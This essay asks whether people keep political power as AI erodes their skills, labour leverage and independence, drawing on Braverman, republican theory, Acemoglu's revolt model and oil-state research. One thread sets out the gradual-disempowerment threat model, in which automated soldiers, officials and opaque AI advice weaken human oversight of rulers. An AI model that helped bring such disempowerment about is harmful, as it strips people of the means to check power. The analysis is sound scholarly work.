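# Can people keep political power when they lose skills, economic independence and access to technology?

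## What does a people's political power depend on?

Political agency is the ability of people, alone and together, to form aims and to change what those who govern them do. People use it when they vote, strike, petition, sue or refuse to pay a tax. An old idea holds that this ability depends on material conditions, because people who feed themselves, own their tools and know their trade are harder to order about than people who rely on others for all of this. Advanced AI has revived this idea because it may change who relies on whom.

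People can have formal rights without having agency. A town may go on electing its council for years after the important decisions have passed to a company or ministry that local voters cannot remove. Rights still help, because a legal right to assemble or strike makes it easier to act, but having a vote does not by itself show that people have influence. Agency also differs from welfare. People can live comfortably under a government they cannot influence, and poor people have sometimes had great political power.

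### Four supports

If a town's bus drivers and mechanics want parliament to limit the length of drivers' shifts, their chances of success depend on much more than whether the limit is a good idea.

People's political power depends partly on leverage, their ability to hurt the powerful by withholding work, taxes, military service or compliance. If bus drivers strike, nurses reach the hospital late, shops open short of staff, and the local member of parliament gets complaints the same morning. But if most residents own cars, or the company can borrow drivers from the next town, the strike mainly hurts the strikers. In either case, the strikers' position weakens as the strike goes on. As the sociologist Chris Smith points out in *Rediscovery of the Labour Process*, owners can store their capital as money or move it elsewhere, while workers cannot store a day's labour and sell it later. A factory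 owner can also threaten to relocate, which is harder for the owner of a bus route.

People's political power also depends on their economic autonomy, the ability to earn a living that political authorities cannot take away as punishment. The political scientist Kelly McMann uses the term for independence from the state, but private employers and landlords can punish people in the same way. If one company runs every bus in town on a contract from the council, a driver who speaks at a rally risks losing the only bus-driving job in town. A driver with three possible employers, or a mechanic with her own garage, risks much less.

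The campaign also needs individuals with civic skills. Somebody has to chair meetings so that the night shift gets a hearing, keep the accounts, read the draft bill and write to the right official. Organising ability is a group's capacity to communicate, agree on aims, recruit, coordinate and keep acting together, and a depot could have very little of it even if it employed forty good speakers.

Finally, the drivers need tools to reach each other, such as phones, a messaging group, a room or a printer. If their only shared channel is the company's rota app, the company can close it on the morning of the strike.

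One support can partly make up for another. Drivers with little leverage may still win if they recruit the passengers, who have votes. Smith mentions the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's related distinction between structural power, which workers get from their place in the economy, and associative power, which they get from their organisations. The supports can also fail together, because drivers with no savings and no other employer cannot hold out long enough to use the leverage they have.

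### Losing a skill, and never having it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill by a person or group because a machine or another party now does the work. The best-known account is Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), a Marxist history of work in the twentieth century.

Braverman argued that employers have a reason to take control of workers' knowledge. An employer buys a worker's time, but how much work gets done in that time depends on the worker, who often knows the job better than the employer does. Managers therefore study the job, write down how to do it, keep the planning for themselves, and hand the work back as detailed instructions. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. Its leading advocate was Frederick Winslow Taylor, who founded "scientific management" in the United States in the late nineteenth century. Taylor wrote that his system would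 reach its full possibilities only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments", and therefore cheaper men, ran almost all the machines in the shop. Braverman traced the point about wages back to Charles Babbage, who argued that an employer who splits a craft into hard and easy parts need pay the skilled rate only for the hard ones.

The thesis matters to politics mainly because workers who lose their skills also lose leverage. In a passage that Smith quotes, Braverman describes the employer's ideal as a workplace where one worker can take another's place "with little disruption". Workers who are that easy to replace would also cause little disruption by striking. Trade unionists saw this at the time. The *International Molders Journal*, in an editorial that Braverman admired, called craftsmanship the "one great asset of the wage worker" and warned that employers were collecting craft knowledge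 to hand it back out in small pieces.

Braverman has had many critics. Some complained that he romanticised craft work and treated workers as passive, according to Qin and Cheon's *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), a review of this literature for people who design computer systems. Later researchers found managers behaving in ways his thesis did not predict. Andrew Friedman described firms that needed workers' initiative and so gave them leeway. Michael Burawoy found that machinists in a Chicago machine shop were so absorbed in the game of beating their quotas that they cooperated without much coercion. Feminist scholars, whose work Smith reviews, objected that Braverman had ignored gender. Male craftsmen had kept women out of their trades, and their bargaining power came partly from this exclusion.

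The evidence on skill partly conflicts with Braverman's thesis. Smith judges that the thesis fits Britain and the United States better than countries with strong apprenticeship systems, and cites a 2013 review by Duncan Gallie that found strong survey evidence of rising skills. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) defends Braverman against readers who reduce the book to a claim that skills steadily decline. That defence is partly fair, since Braverman called the polarising of skill the most powerful force acting on work and denied that it was the only one. But Braverman also wrote of an "incessant lowering of the working class as a whole" below its earlier level of skill, which Gallie's survey evidence contradicts. Gallie also found that rising skills did not necessarily give employees more influence at work. This finding matters more for political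 agency because, if it is right, training alone will not give people a say.

Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill at all, because the learner uses the tool from the start. A bus dispatcher who drew up timetables by hand for ten years before switching to software may get rusty, but she knows what she used to do and can probably relearn it. A dispatcher who has only ever used the software has no earlier skill to recover. Braverman noticed that workers feel the loss of a craft far more keenly while it is happening than once the new conditions are widespread. Never-skilling is likely to provoke even less protest, because the people affected never had the skill.

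The political effect of losing a skill also depends on whether one person or a whole society has lost it. Most people cannot bake bread or set a bone, and they are better off leaving it to bakers and doctors. Braverman accepted this. He wrote that dividing trades among people may enhance both the individual and the species, but he condemned splitting a single trade into fragments. He was more pessimistic about the "atrophy of competence", his term for a population finding almost everything easier to buy than to do for itself. Even then, some people in the society still have the skills. The political difficulty starts when few people have them and all of those people answer to the same person or organization. If a hundred towns rent the same timetabling software and their dispatchers have retired, the supplier can dictate terms to the towns, which it could not do while they employed people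 able to draw up a timetable. Distributed capability means that many independent people and groups hold skills and tools, so that no single person or organization can withdraw them.

### Dependence and submission

The idea that dependence makes people submissive is much older than Braverman. James Harrington argued in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656) that whoever lacks bread becomes the servant of whoever will feed him, and that a man who feeds a whole people has them "under his empire". He concluded that the form of government naturally follows the ownership of land. If one man owns about three-quarters of the land, the result is absolute monarchy. If nobles and clergy own that much, the result is mixed monarchy, and if the people do, it is a commonwealth. Force can hold up a government that does not match the pattern of ownership, but usually not for long. Thomas Hobbes had argued that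 power comes down to the sword. Harrington replied that soldiers hold the sword, that an army is "a beast that has a great belly", and that whoever owns the land that feeds the army will end up commanding it.

Thomas Jefferson argued in *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785) that economic dependence corrupts people's character because it "begets subservience and venality". He thought farmers who live by their own soil and effort stay honest, while people who depend on the "caprice of customers" do not, so he wanted America to leave manufacturing to Europe.

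Jefferson was a slaveholder, and the same book contains much of the case against him. In the chapter just before his praise of farmers, he wrote that very few slave owners ever did any labour themselves. Those Virginians owed their independence to people they kept totally dependent. Jefferson did not think this dependence had made the enslaved safely obedient. He feared that they and their masters might change places, and he wrote that the spirit of the slave was "rising from the dust".

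The idea was also used to keep people from voting. *The Social Conditions of Freedom* recounts that the English jurist William Blackstone defended property qualifications by arguing that men without property would be dominated by others and so had no will of their own to express. His argument takes their dependence as given. A country could just as well let them vote and make them less dependent, or protect them with a secret ballot.

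American history is rough evidence against Harrington and Jefferson, because political rights widened while economic independence of Jefferson's kind nearly disappeared. By Braverman's figures, which almost certainly exclude enslaved people, perhaps four-fifths of the population worked for themselves in the early nineteenth century. That share fell to about a third by 1870 and a tenth by 1970. Over the same period the vote spread to men without property, to women and, after long obstruction, to Black citizens in the South. Wage earners may have made up for their lost economic independence with leverage and organisation. If so, Harrington and Jefferson were right that power needs material support but wrong about which kind.

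The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the idea its main modern form. Harrington and Jefferson had predicted how dependent people would behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) presents Pettit's view that someone who lives at another's mercy is unfree, whatever either of them does. He calls freedom in this sense non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in your life at will and with impunity. The usual rival view is that freedom is non-interference, so you are free as long as others in fact leave you alone.

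The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on *Republicanism* has two examples of how people can face little interference and still lack freedom, because someone else can do as they like with them. A slave whose master is kind, or who learns to keep the master in a good mood, suffers little interference but is still a slave. A colony that a distant empire mostly ignores may face fewer laws than it will after independence, when its own government starts making them, yet few people would say that independence had made it less free. In both cases, gaining freedom might make people's welfare better or worse.

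Critics since William Paley in 1785 have suspected that non-domination just means being secure against interference. Pettit answers that an exceptionally kind master might provide that security and would still be a master. The remedy is to reduce the master's power or the subject's dependency, not to improve the master's character. Republicans disagree over the harder question of when power counts as arbitrary. Some think power is not arbitrary if effective, publicly known rules control it. Others think the people subject to the power must control it themselves, and on that view a people without political agency is unfree however well its rulers behave.

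### Cheap weapons and expensive ones

George Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in the magazine *Tribune* in October 1945, argues that when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, the age tends towards despotism, and that when it is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance". Orwell admitted that there could be exceptions. Almost anyone could make a musket, and the American and French revolutions succeeded in the age of the musket. Rifles were more complicated, but scores of countries could produce them and smugglers could carry them. Tanks and bombers needed heavy industry. Orwell expected the atomic bomb, which he thought only three or four countries could build, to leave "subject peoples and oppressed classes" with even less hope.

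Orwell was mostly wrong on that last point. Within about thirty years, most of the European colonies in Asia and Africa had become independent, although their rulers had far better weapons. The bomb was of little use against a boycott or a guerrilla war, and colonies had become costly to hold. Superior weapons are therefore not decisive if a ruler still needs people's cooperation. Orwell's rule is more useful as a prompt to ask who can make a tool and who can take it away. A smuggled rifle works without the manufacturer's consent, whereas a phone, though cheap, depends on a network that somebody else can switch off.

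### Why AI raises the question again

Earlier machines usually took over particular trades, and employers still needed people for other work. AI systems can already do a wide range of skilled mental work, including the writing and planning that go into a political campaign, so they could weaken several supports of political power at once. If AI replaced most labour, strikes would lose much of their force. Two arguments build on that possibility. The thesis of gradual disempowerment is that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. The "intelligence curse" argument is that owners of labour-replacing AI would lose the incentive to invest in people, as rulers of oil states may. Researchers have also begun experiments on whether relying on AI erodes skills or stops people from learning them. Orwell's question about tools applies to AI too. An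 open-weight model's trained parameters are free to download, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the developer's continuing permission, but a company that keeps a model on its own servers can cut users off.

How far any of this happens depends on more than the technology. Braverman insisted that societies with similar machines can organise work in very different ways, and AI could in principle spread skills as well as concentrate them. In *System of Politics*, Harrington wrote that a people able to live on their own, if they accept masters, must waste what they have on maintaining those masters. He assumed that rulers live off the people they rule and that their armies need food, but AI might change that.

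## Why might rulers listen less to people whose work they no longer need?

Harrington thought that whoever fed the army would command it. Rulers in later centuries raised most of their money and soldiers from their own people. According to the leverage argument, people won many of their rights because rulers needed this money and these soldiers, and rulers who stopped needing the people would have less reason to respect those rights.

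### What rulers got in return for rights

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how AI could end rulers' need for people's work, and it draws its history from Charles Tilly and Margaret Levi. Tilly, a sociologist, argued that states became more inclusive and responsive largely because they relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. Levi, a political scientist, stressed that governments depend on voluntary compliance. A tax office cannot prosecute half the country, so a government that needs the money has to keep most people willing to pay.

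Soldiers could bargain too, because a ruler who asks people to risk their lives has to offer something in return. A promise of money after the war is easy to break. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and last, reports the economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni's view that the vote was a more believable reward. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, which fits this view. But wars also bring down governments and stir up unrest, so the timing alone does not show that rulers extended the vote to recruit soldiers.

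Industrial employers in Britain and the United States began to need educated workers in the late nineteenth century. That gave workers bargaining power and made public schooling more attractive to people in power. Von Knebel thinks this explanation is incomplete, because schooling benefits employers only after decades and all of them share the gains, so a single factory owner had little reason to want it.

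### How AI could change the bargain

AI could in principle replace the taxes, work and soldiers that rulers now get from their people. If AI systems did most of the work, governments could tax the companies that owned them. Automated weapons and surveillance could replace many soldiers and police officers, and software could replace many of the officials who carry out government decisions. Rulers might still choose to treat people well, but treating them badly would no longer make rulers poorer or cause them to lose wars.

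Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit influence, which people exert on purpose by voting, striking or boycotting a company, from implicit influence, which people have because others need them. For example, a government that starves its workforce ends up with a weak economy, even if nobody protests. They suspect that implicit influence matters more, and that people overlook it because no society has yet been without it. They point out that about 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If AI took over most of that work, people would lose wages, and therefore much of their influence as consumers over what the economy produces.

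This can happen without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on human staff may lose customers to one that does not, and a government may automate because it fears its rivals will. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that governments would reliably restrain companies, since those that grow rich from AI can spend the money on lobbying.

In the milder scenario, called relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer from shares or public payments, but play a smaller part in economic and political decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is more speculative, because it would happen only if people who still had money and votes failed to stop it.

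In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. In their view, states build schools and companies pay high salaries largely because it is profitable. A government that earned its money from AI would lose its economic reason to fund schools, so they think teaching jobs would not be safe even if parents always wanted human teachers. They expect such a government to have less reason to invest in people than oil states do, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to staff their ministries and armies.

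But voters in a democracy could remove a government that closed the schools, so the argument also needs a reason why votes would have less effect. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that elections might continue while politicians relied on AI for advice and legislation that neither they nor the voters could understand. They also think a government that collected little tax from ordinary people would lose less by rolling back their liberties. The economist Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that elites would have an incentive to undo twentieth-century reforms such as public education once rich and poor no longer depended on each other. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to prepare for.

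Von Knebel adds that competition between political systems made it risky for a ruler to abolish elections, because the country could fall behind. Democracies have tended to win their wars, and he cites an estimate that a country's GDP per person rises by about 20% after it becomes democratic. Democracies have also handled information better than centralised states such as the Soviet Union, whose planners could not process all they needed to know. He thinks this is the advantage AI is most likely to remove, because AI could do the planners' work. His conclusion depends on a chain of forecasts, and he concedes that democracy is too recent for the historical evidence to be strong.

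All these versions assume that AI replaces a great deal of labour. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) reports that current models give widely different predictions of which occupations are vulnerable. Some people could also lose much more leverage than others. If a country still needed its electricians, they could bring it to a halt by refusing to work, though they might use that power only for their own benefit.

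### When a revolt pays

People without votes or jobs can still threaten to overthrow their rulers. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that Western elites in the nineteenth century gave people the vote mainly to prevent unrest and revolution. *Lecture 8. Institutional Change and Democratization* (Acemoglu, 2019) sets out a simple model of this idea.

A rich elite receives a share θ (theta) of national income, and the poor majority divide the remaining 1 − θ equally. A revolt always succeeds in this model, but it permanently destroys a share μ (mu) of income. The rebels then divide the surviving 1 − μ among themselves, and the elite get nothing. So a revolt pays when

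1 − μ > 1 − θ, which is the same as θ > μ.

Suppose a revolt would destroy half of all income and leave the rest to the majority. If the elite take 60% of income, the majority would gain by revolting, because their share would rise from 40% to 50% of the old income. If the elite take only 40%, the majority already have 60% and would lose by revolting. These amounts would be the same every year, so looking further ahead does not change the answer.

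The model leaves out a large obstacle to revolution, which is that each person has a reason to let others go first. A revolution benefits people who stayed at home as well as people who fought, and the fighters may die. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North‐Korea?*, criticises Acemoglu and Robinson for setting this problem aside and inferring a group's behaviour directly from its shared interest. Acemoglu's lecture gives a partial answer. In most periods people cannot coordinate, so the model sets μ to 1, which means a revolt would gain them nothing. Occasionally they can coordinate, and μ falls. But the model treats these occasions as random, so it cannot explain why some peoples organise and others do not.

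### Why elites grant the vote instead of paying people off

An elite facing a credible revolt could give the protesters money, but it would have no reason to keep paying once they went home and the danger passed. The protesters know this in advance, so they compare a revolution now with payments that will last only as long as they are a threat.

In the model, the vote helps because it lets the poor majority choose the tax rate they prefer next year, after the protests have ended. Acemoglu describes democratisation as a way for the elite to commit themselves to sharing income later.

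Elites do not always have to grant the vote. If the rebels would also lose a lot in a revolt, temporary payments can be enough to prevent one. Payments work better when opportunities to revolt come often, because the elite will then have to pay often. When opportunities are rare, people have little reason to believe promises of future payments, and the elite may have to grant the vote. Threatening to revolt at the next opportunity if payments stop makes somewhat larger promises believable, but only up to a limit.

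If people expect automation to end their ability to revolt, a promise of future payments would be nearly worthless to them, and they should demand something that lasts after that ability is gone. The vote might qualify if an elite cannot take it back, which Acemoglu's basic model assumes. If an elite can take it back, the vote is not secure either, because people who can never revolt again cannot punish a government for cancelling elections. Drago and Laine similarly argue that autocrats who built welfare states for fear of revolt, as in Oman, could always go back to repression.

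### An illustration in which revolts can fail

Acemoglu's rebels always win. The model becomes more useful for thinking about automation with one change, which is an illustration and not part of his lecture. Suppose a revolt succeeds with probability q, and that failed rebels end up with nothing. A revolt then pays on average when

q(1 − μ) > 1 − θ.

If a revolt would destroy half of income, so that μ = 0.5, the condition works out as follows.

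| Elite's share of income (θ) | Everyone else's share (1 − θ) | Chance of success above which a revolt pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | no chance is high enough |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Automation could raise θ, the elite's share of income, because more income would go to the owners of machines. It could also lower q, the chance that a revolt succeeds, because rulers would have better surveillance and weapons. Suppose the elite begin with 60% of income and a revolt has a 90% chance of success. Revolting is worth 0.45 to the majority and not revolting is worth 0.4, so the elite have to make concessions. If the elite's share rises to 90% and the chance of success falls to 10%, revolting is worth only 0.05 and not revolting is worth 0.1. The elite are then safer than before, even though the majority have lost three-quarters of their income share. If the chance of success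 had fallen only to 30%, revolting would be worth 0.15 and the elite would still have to make concessions.

So in this illustration, fear of revolt protects people's share of income only up to about q(1 − μ), however much the economy produces. If μ is one half, that share is 45% when q is 0.9 and 5% when q is 0.1.

The result also depends on what happens to failed rebels. If they just went back to their old incomes, any chance of success would make rebellion worthwhile whenever θ exceeded μ, so a ruler who can identify and punish rebels gains a lot. It is unclear whether automation would lower or raise μ. Automated factories might keep running during a revolution, or their owners might be able to disable them from abroad.

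Rising inequality also gives elites more reason to resist. In Acemoglu's model, a poor majority votes for higher taxes when the elite's share is larger. Von Knebel cites the political scientist Carles Boix, who argues that elites are more willing to tolerate democracy when incomes are fairly equal or when they can move their capital abroad to escape high taxes. A more unequal country could have both angrier citizens and more stubborn rulers, and much would depend on who was likely to win.

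### Who makes a revolt succeed?

Opposition movements led by industrial workers have the best record of being followed by democracy. In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) recorded which social group, such as industrial workers, the urban middle classes or peasants, dominated opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006. They then checked whether democracy followed, comparing the movements with one another and with cases with no organised mass opposition. Movements led by industrial workers or the urban middle classes more often ended in democracy. After allowing for other explanations, they called the link for workers "very robust" and the evidence for the middle classes mixed.

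*We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, a summary of the same study, adds that peasant-led protests rarely brought democratic reform. It suggests that workers succeed because unions, social democratic parties and international labour networks help them coordinate. Part of their success could then come from their ability to organise rather than their ability to withhold labour. If so, workers who lost their economic importance might keep some of their power, as long as their organisations survived.

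Tactics matter too. Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen report in *The Pillars of Protest* that 69% of movements dominated by industrial workers were nonviolent, compared with 25% of peasant-led ones, and that nonviolent movements more often bring democracy. Students can do little economic damage by skipping lectures, but their movements also tend to succeed, apparently because they favour nonviolence. Broad alliances do well too. Dahlum's *Joining forces* (2023) explores whether this is because a varied crowd is more likely to include people with ties to the soldiers facing it.

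Those ties matter because soldiers can refuse to shoot. When protests spread from the Romanian city of Timișoara in 1989, members of the security forces began to side with the crowds. After a week the defence minister, Victor Stănculescu, ordered the troops to withdraw, and the regime of Nicolae Ceaușescu fell. Dahl and colleagues cite a finding by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan that nonviolent campaigns are 46 times more likely to succeed if large parts of the security forces desert the regime. This is presumably a ratio of odds, because if it compared probabilities, campaigns without such desertions could succeed at most about 2% of the time. The figure overstates the effect of desertion itself, because soldiers are quicker to abandon a ruler who already seems likely to fall.

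Kulveit and colleagues note that a government that relies on human forces cannot badly mistreat the part of the population its soldiers come from, and that soldiers and police can refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints. A ruler would still need some people to maintain and direct the machines, but a small staff is easier to select for loyalty and to pay well. In the illustration above, automation would lower q even if the public became angrier and better organised.

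Beijing's response to the 2019 Hong Kong protests suggests what can happen when a ruler does not need the protesters' cooperation. The movement was large and mostly nonviolent, and the pro-democracy camp won 81% of the seats in that year's local elections. Beijing, which could draw on money and forces from far outside the city, imposed a national security law in 2020. By May 2022 the authorities had arrested more than 10,000 people for protest-related offences.

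Soldiers' refusal to obey a ruler does not always help democracy either, because an army that can remove a ruler can also install the next one. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* covers 36 civilian revolts since 1945 that brought down a regime. The larger and more open the military's role, the less likely democracy was to follow.

Technology could also help rebels. Von Knebel mentions a prediction that autonomous weapons will become widely available to non-state groups within two decades. Their spread would restore some of the balance of power between rulers and the people that Orwell saw in the musket. But it would also arm terrorists and criminals, so few people would choose it as a safeguard.

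### Did fear of revolt bring democracy?

Von Knebel doubts that fear of being overthrown was the main force behind modern democracy. He finds little correlation between countries having heavily armed citizens and their being democratic. Libyans under Muammar al-Qaddafi owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but rebels still needed NATO air power to help bring him down. This evidence concerns guns, though, and rulers can also fear a general strike or a mutiny. Von Knebel acknowledges the argument that rebels can pressure rulers without being able to win, as long as suppressing them would take a lot of resources. He also quotes Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform, as wanting "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

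Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015) quotes a different objection from Roger Congleton. He argues that governments between 1830 and 1930 nearly always adopted liberal reforms through existing constitutional procedures. No country had a large revolt before every reform, and many big demonstrations had no obvious effect. This counts against the idea that crowds directly forced each reform, but less against Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that elites reform to avoid a revolt, because a reform made in time would prevent the revolt.

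That reply makes the theory hard to test, because a successful threat leaves little evidence. Two economists, Aidt and Jensen, got around this by studying revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which might alarm a government even when its own country was calm. In two samples of European countries between 1820 and 1938, they found strong support for the theory that the threat of revolution led governments to extend the vote, some evidence that war did so, and little for the rival theory that democracy follows from modernisation. A revolution next door might also have spread democratic ideas, so fear need not explain the whole pattern. Still, the study is better evidence than gun ownership, and it suggests that von Knebel's dismissal was too quick.

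It is less certain whether mass protest still works as it did. Dahl and colleagues describe an unpublished analysis in which nonviolent mobilisation clearly promoted democracy only between 1980 and 2010. Dahl (2026) warns in *Only a Moment in Time* that claims of a recent decline in protest's effectiveness have rested largely on descriptive trends that take too little account of uncertainty. If protest has become less effective, the change began well before any army was automated.

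### Law, property and habit

People who have no leverage may still have rights that others respect. A court can order a government to pay a pension to someone who will never work again. People who own shares in AI companies would grow richer as AI replaced labour. The wealthy also have their own reasons to uphold the law, because the laws that stop a government from seizing a widow's house also protect their data centres.

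However, property law protects people in proportion to what they own, and many people own very little. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people write, interpret and enforce laws, that states have seized property and revoked rights before, and that AI could take over much of the legal work. A court judgment against the government helps only if officials carry it out or if the government would face consequences for ignoring it. The interests of the wealthy give other people some protection, but the wealthy could agree to respect one another's property while cutting everyone else's benefits.

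Habit is probably a stronger defence, because people often keep their rights after the bargain that produced them has ended. France and Germany both suspended conscription after the Cold War, and neither took the vote from the young men it no longer called up, which would be hard to explain if political rights simply followed military need. Supporters of the leverage argument can answer that both governments still needed those men as workers and taxpayers, and that AI might remove every kind of need at once. That is a fair answer, but it also means that no past case fully tests the argument.

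Established democracies can decay too. Von Knebel cites research which found that about four in five democracies break down once they start to become more autocratic. Economic development made this decline less likely to start but did not help to stop it. Much therefore depends on whether people act while they still have leverage, for instance by securing part ownership of AI.

Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can overcome bad incentives, as in Norway. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest and capable bureaucracy when it found oil, and it put the proceeds into a public fund now worth over $300,000 per person. They doubt that many countries could do the same. Even Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and it has always needed its own people as workers, soldiers and officials. No country has yet shown that its institutions would survive if the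 government no longer needed its people in any of these roles.

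## Do people who live on public payments lose their political voice?

Oil states are the nearest existing cases of governments that do not need their people's work, and Drago and Laine base much of their argument for the intelligence curse on them. A rentier state gets most of its money from a source, such as oil, that does not depend on its people's work. In the Gulf's rentier states, many citizens live on public salaries, subsidies and allowances, and the governments are authoritarian. But American pensioners also live largely on public payments, and they are among the most politically active Americans. Public payments alone therefore cannot explain why Gulf governments are authoritarian.

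### How oil money might weaken people's voice

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) draws several explanations from earlier studies of oil-rich countries. One, which extends Tilly's argument about taxes, is that a ruler who sells oil can tax people lightly, and people who pay little tax have little reason to demand a say in government. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, doubted that Europe's history applied to the Middle East. He found that heavy taxes in the region had set off revolts, especially in the countryside, but had not led to pressure for democracy.

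Oil also lets a government buy loyalty with jobs, subsidies and contracts. Most autocrats do some of this, but oil pays for much more of it. The same money can keep people from organising on their own. Kiren Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent civic institutions and set up others to serve their own aims. Ruth First found no consistent policy in Libya against an independent business class, although state ventures left that class little room to grow.

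Finally, a government can use oil money to pay for soldiers and police. An oil boom in the Republic of Congo in the 1990s helped the government build up its army and train a special presidential guard. People in such a country may want democracy as much as people elsewhere.

If oil states stay authoritarian because public money keeps their citizens content, then public payments contribute to those citizens' lack of political power. But if these states stay authoritarian because their police are well funded, ending the payments would make citizens poorer without making them freer.

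### Are oil states less democratic?

Ross tested these ideas on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured reliance on oil by a country's exports of oil, gas and coal as a percentage of GDP, and scored governments from 0 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). He checked how well this reliance predicted a country's score five years later, after allowing for its earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population, the year, and whether it was one of the rich, mostly Western members of the OECD.

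Each additional percentage point of GDP from fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower. For Kuwait, where fuel exports were 46% of GDP in 1995, that amounts to about 1.5 points.

Oil seemed to harm democracy more in poor countries. Ross used his model to predict what would happen if a country of 20 million people with no oil exports began to export $10 billion of oil a year. The exports would make people richer, which favours democracy, but would also make the country more reliant on oil. The model predicted that the country's democracy score would fall by 0.93 points if income had been $800 per person, and by 0.16 points if it had been $8,000.

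Farm exports did not have this effect. That fits the leverage argument, because farming employs many more people per dollar of exports than oil drilling does. But farm income goes mostly to private owners, while oil income often goes to the state, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

Ross's evidence on how oil hinders democracy is weaker. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and controlling for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Controlling for government spending reduced it by 7%, and for military spending by 6%. Most of the effect remained unexplained. The link between taxes and democracy also faded when Ross looked two or three years ahead, which is surprising if paying tax gives people a lasting claim to representation.

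Comparing countries can also mislead. Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in many ways besides oil, and Ross could adjust for only some of them. When he adjusted for whatever else the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula have in common, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60%, though it remained statistically significant. In a footnote, he reports that oil had no significant effect in a tougher test, a fixed-effects model, which essentially compares each country only with itself at other times.

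### The dispute over oil's effect

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that oil and mineral wealth makes countries authoritarian. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they used data going back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as they relied more on these resources. If a country was just as authoritarian before it found oil, oil is a poor explanation for its government.

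Haber and Menaldo examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources. In only eight did democracy tend to fall as resource income rose, as the theory of a "resource curse" predicts. In 19, democracy tended to rise with resource income, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In a wider analysis of 163 countries, which also compared each country with itself over time, more oil income went with slightly more democracy. They concluded that there was no general resource curse.

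Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the period before the 1970s and wrong about the period since. Before 1918, no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person in a year, and only four did as late as 1949, so most of those two centuries contain almost no evidence about oil. Outside the West, foreign companies also kept most of the oil profits until the 1970s. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, this raised governments' share of the profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The theory is about rulers who have oil money, so it should not apply to the period before they got it.

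Andersen and Ross also objected to judging oil's effect on democracy from oil producers alone. Many of these countries became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed more and faster. The table shows a country's percentage chance of becoming democratic in any one year, by how much oil it produced per person.

| Period | Under $100 of oil | $100 or more | Under $500 of oil | $500 or more |
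|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70 | 1.56 | 3.51 | 0.74 |

At the later rates, about 31% of authoritarian countries with little or no oil would become democratic within ten years, compared with about 15% of those producing at least $100 worth of oil per person.

The change also appears when Andersen and Ross compare countries with themselves over time, as Haber and Menaldo did. But its size depends heavily on the year they assume oil's influence changed. If they choose 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years, and if they choose 1984, the same increase lowers it by 4.7 points. Even after 1984, oil income explained only about 3% of the variation in oil-producing countries' scores. Andersen and Ross also concede that they cannot prove nationalisation caused the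 change.

Later research mostly supports Andersen and Ross. Ranjit Lall (2017) used statistical methods to fill gaps in the data and sided with them against Haber and Menaldo. *Oil discoveries and democracy* estimates, for each country, how democratic it would have been without its oil. After the peak of discoveries, the countries' actual level of democracy was on average 8% lower than that, although Gabon, which had a period of political reform, was an exception. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of 29 earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that was too large to dismiss. The link varied widely between regions and kinds of institution, so the average is a poor guide to any one country.

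The evidence is clearest for countries that are already authoritarian. Ross (2015) reviewed the research in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and concluded that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. Between 1960 and 2008, no authoritarian country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully transitioned to democracy. Studies disagree about whether oil weakens existing democracies, and several find that it makes them more stable.

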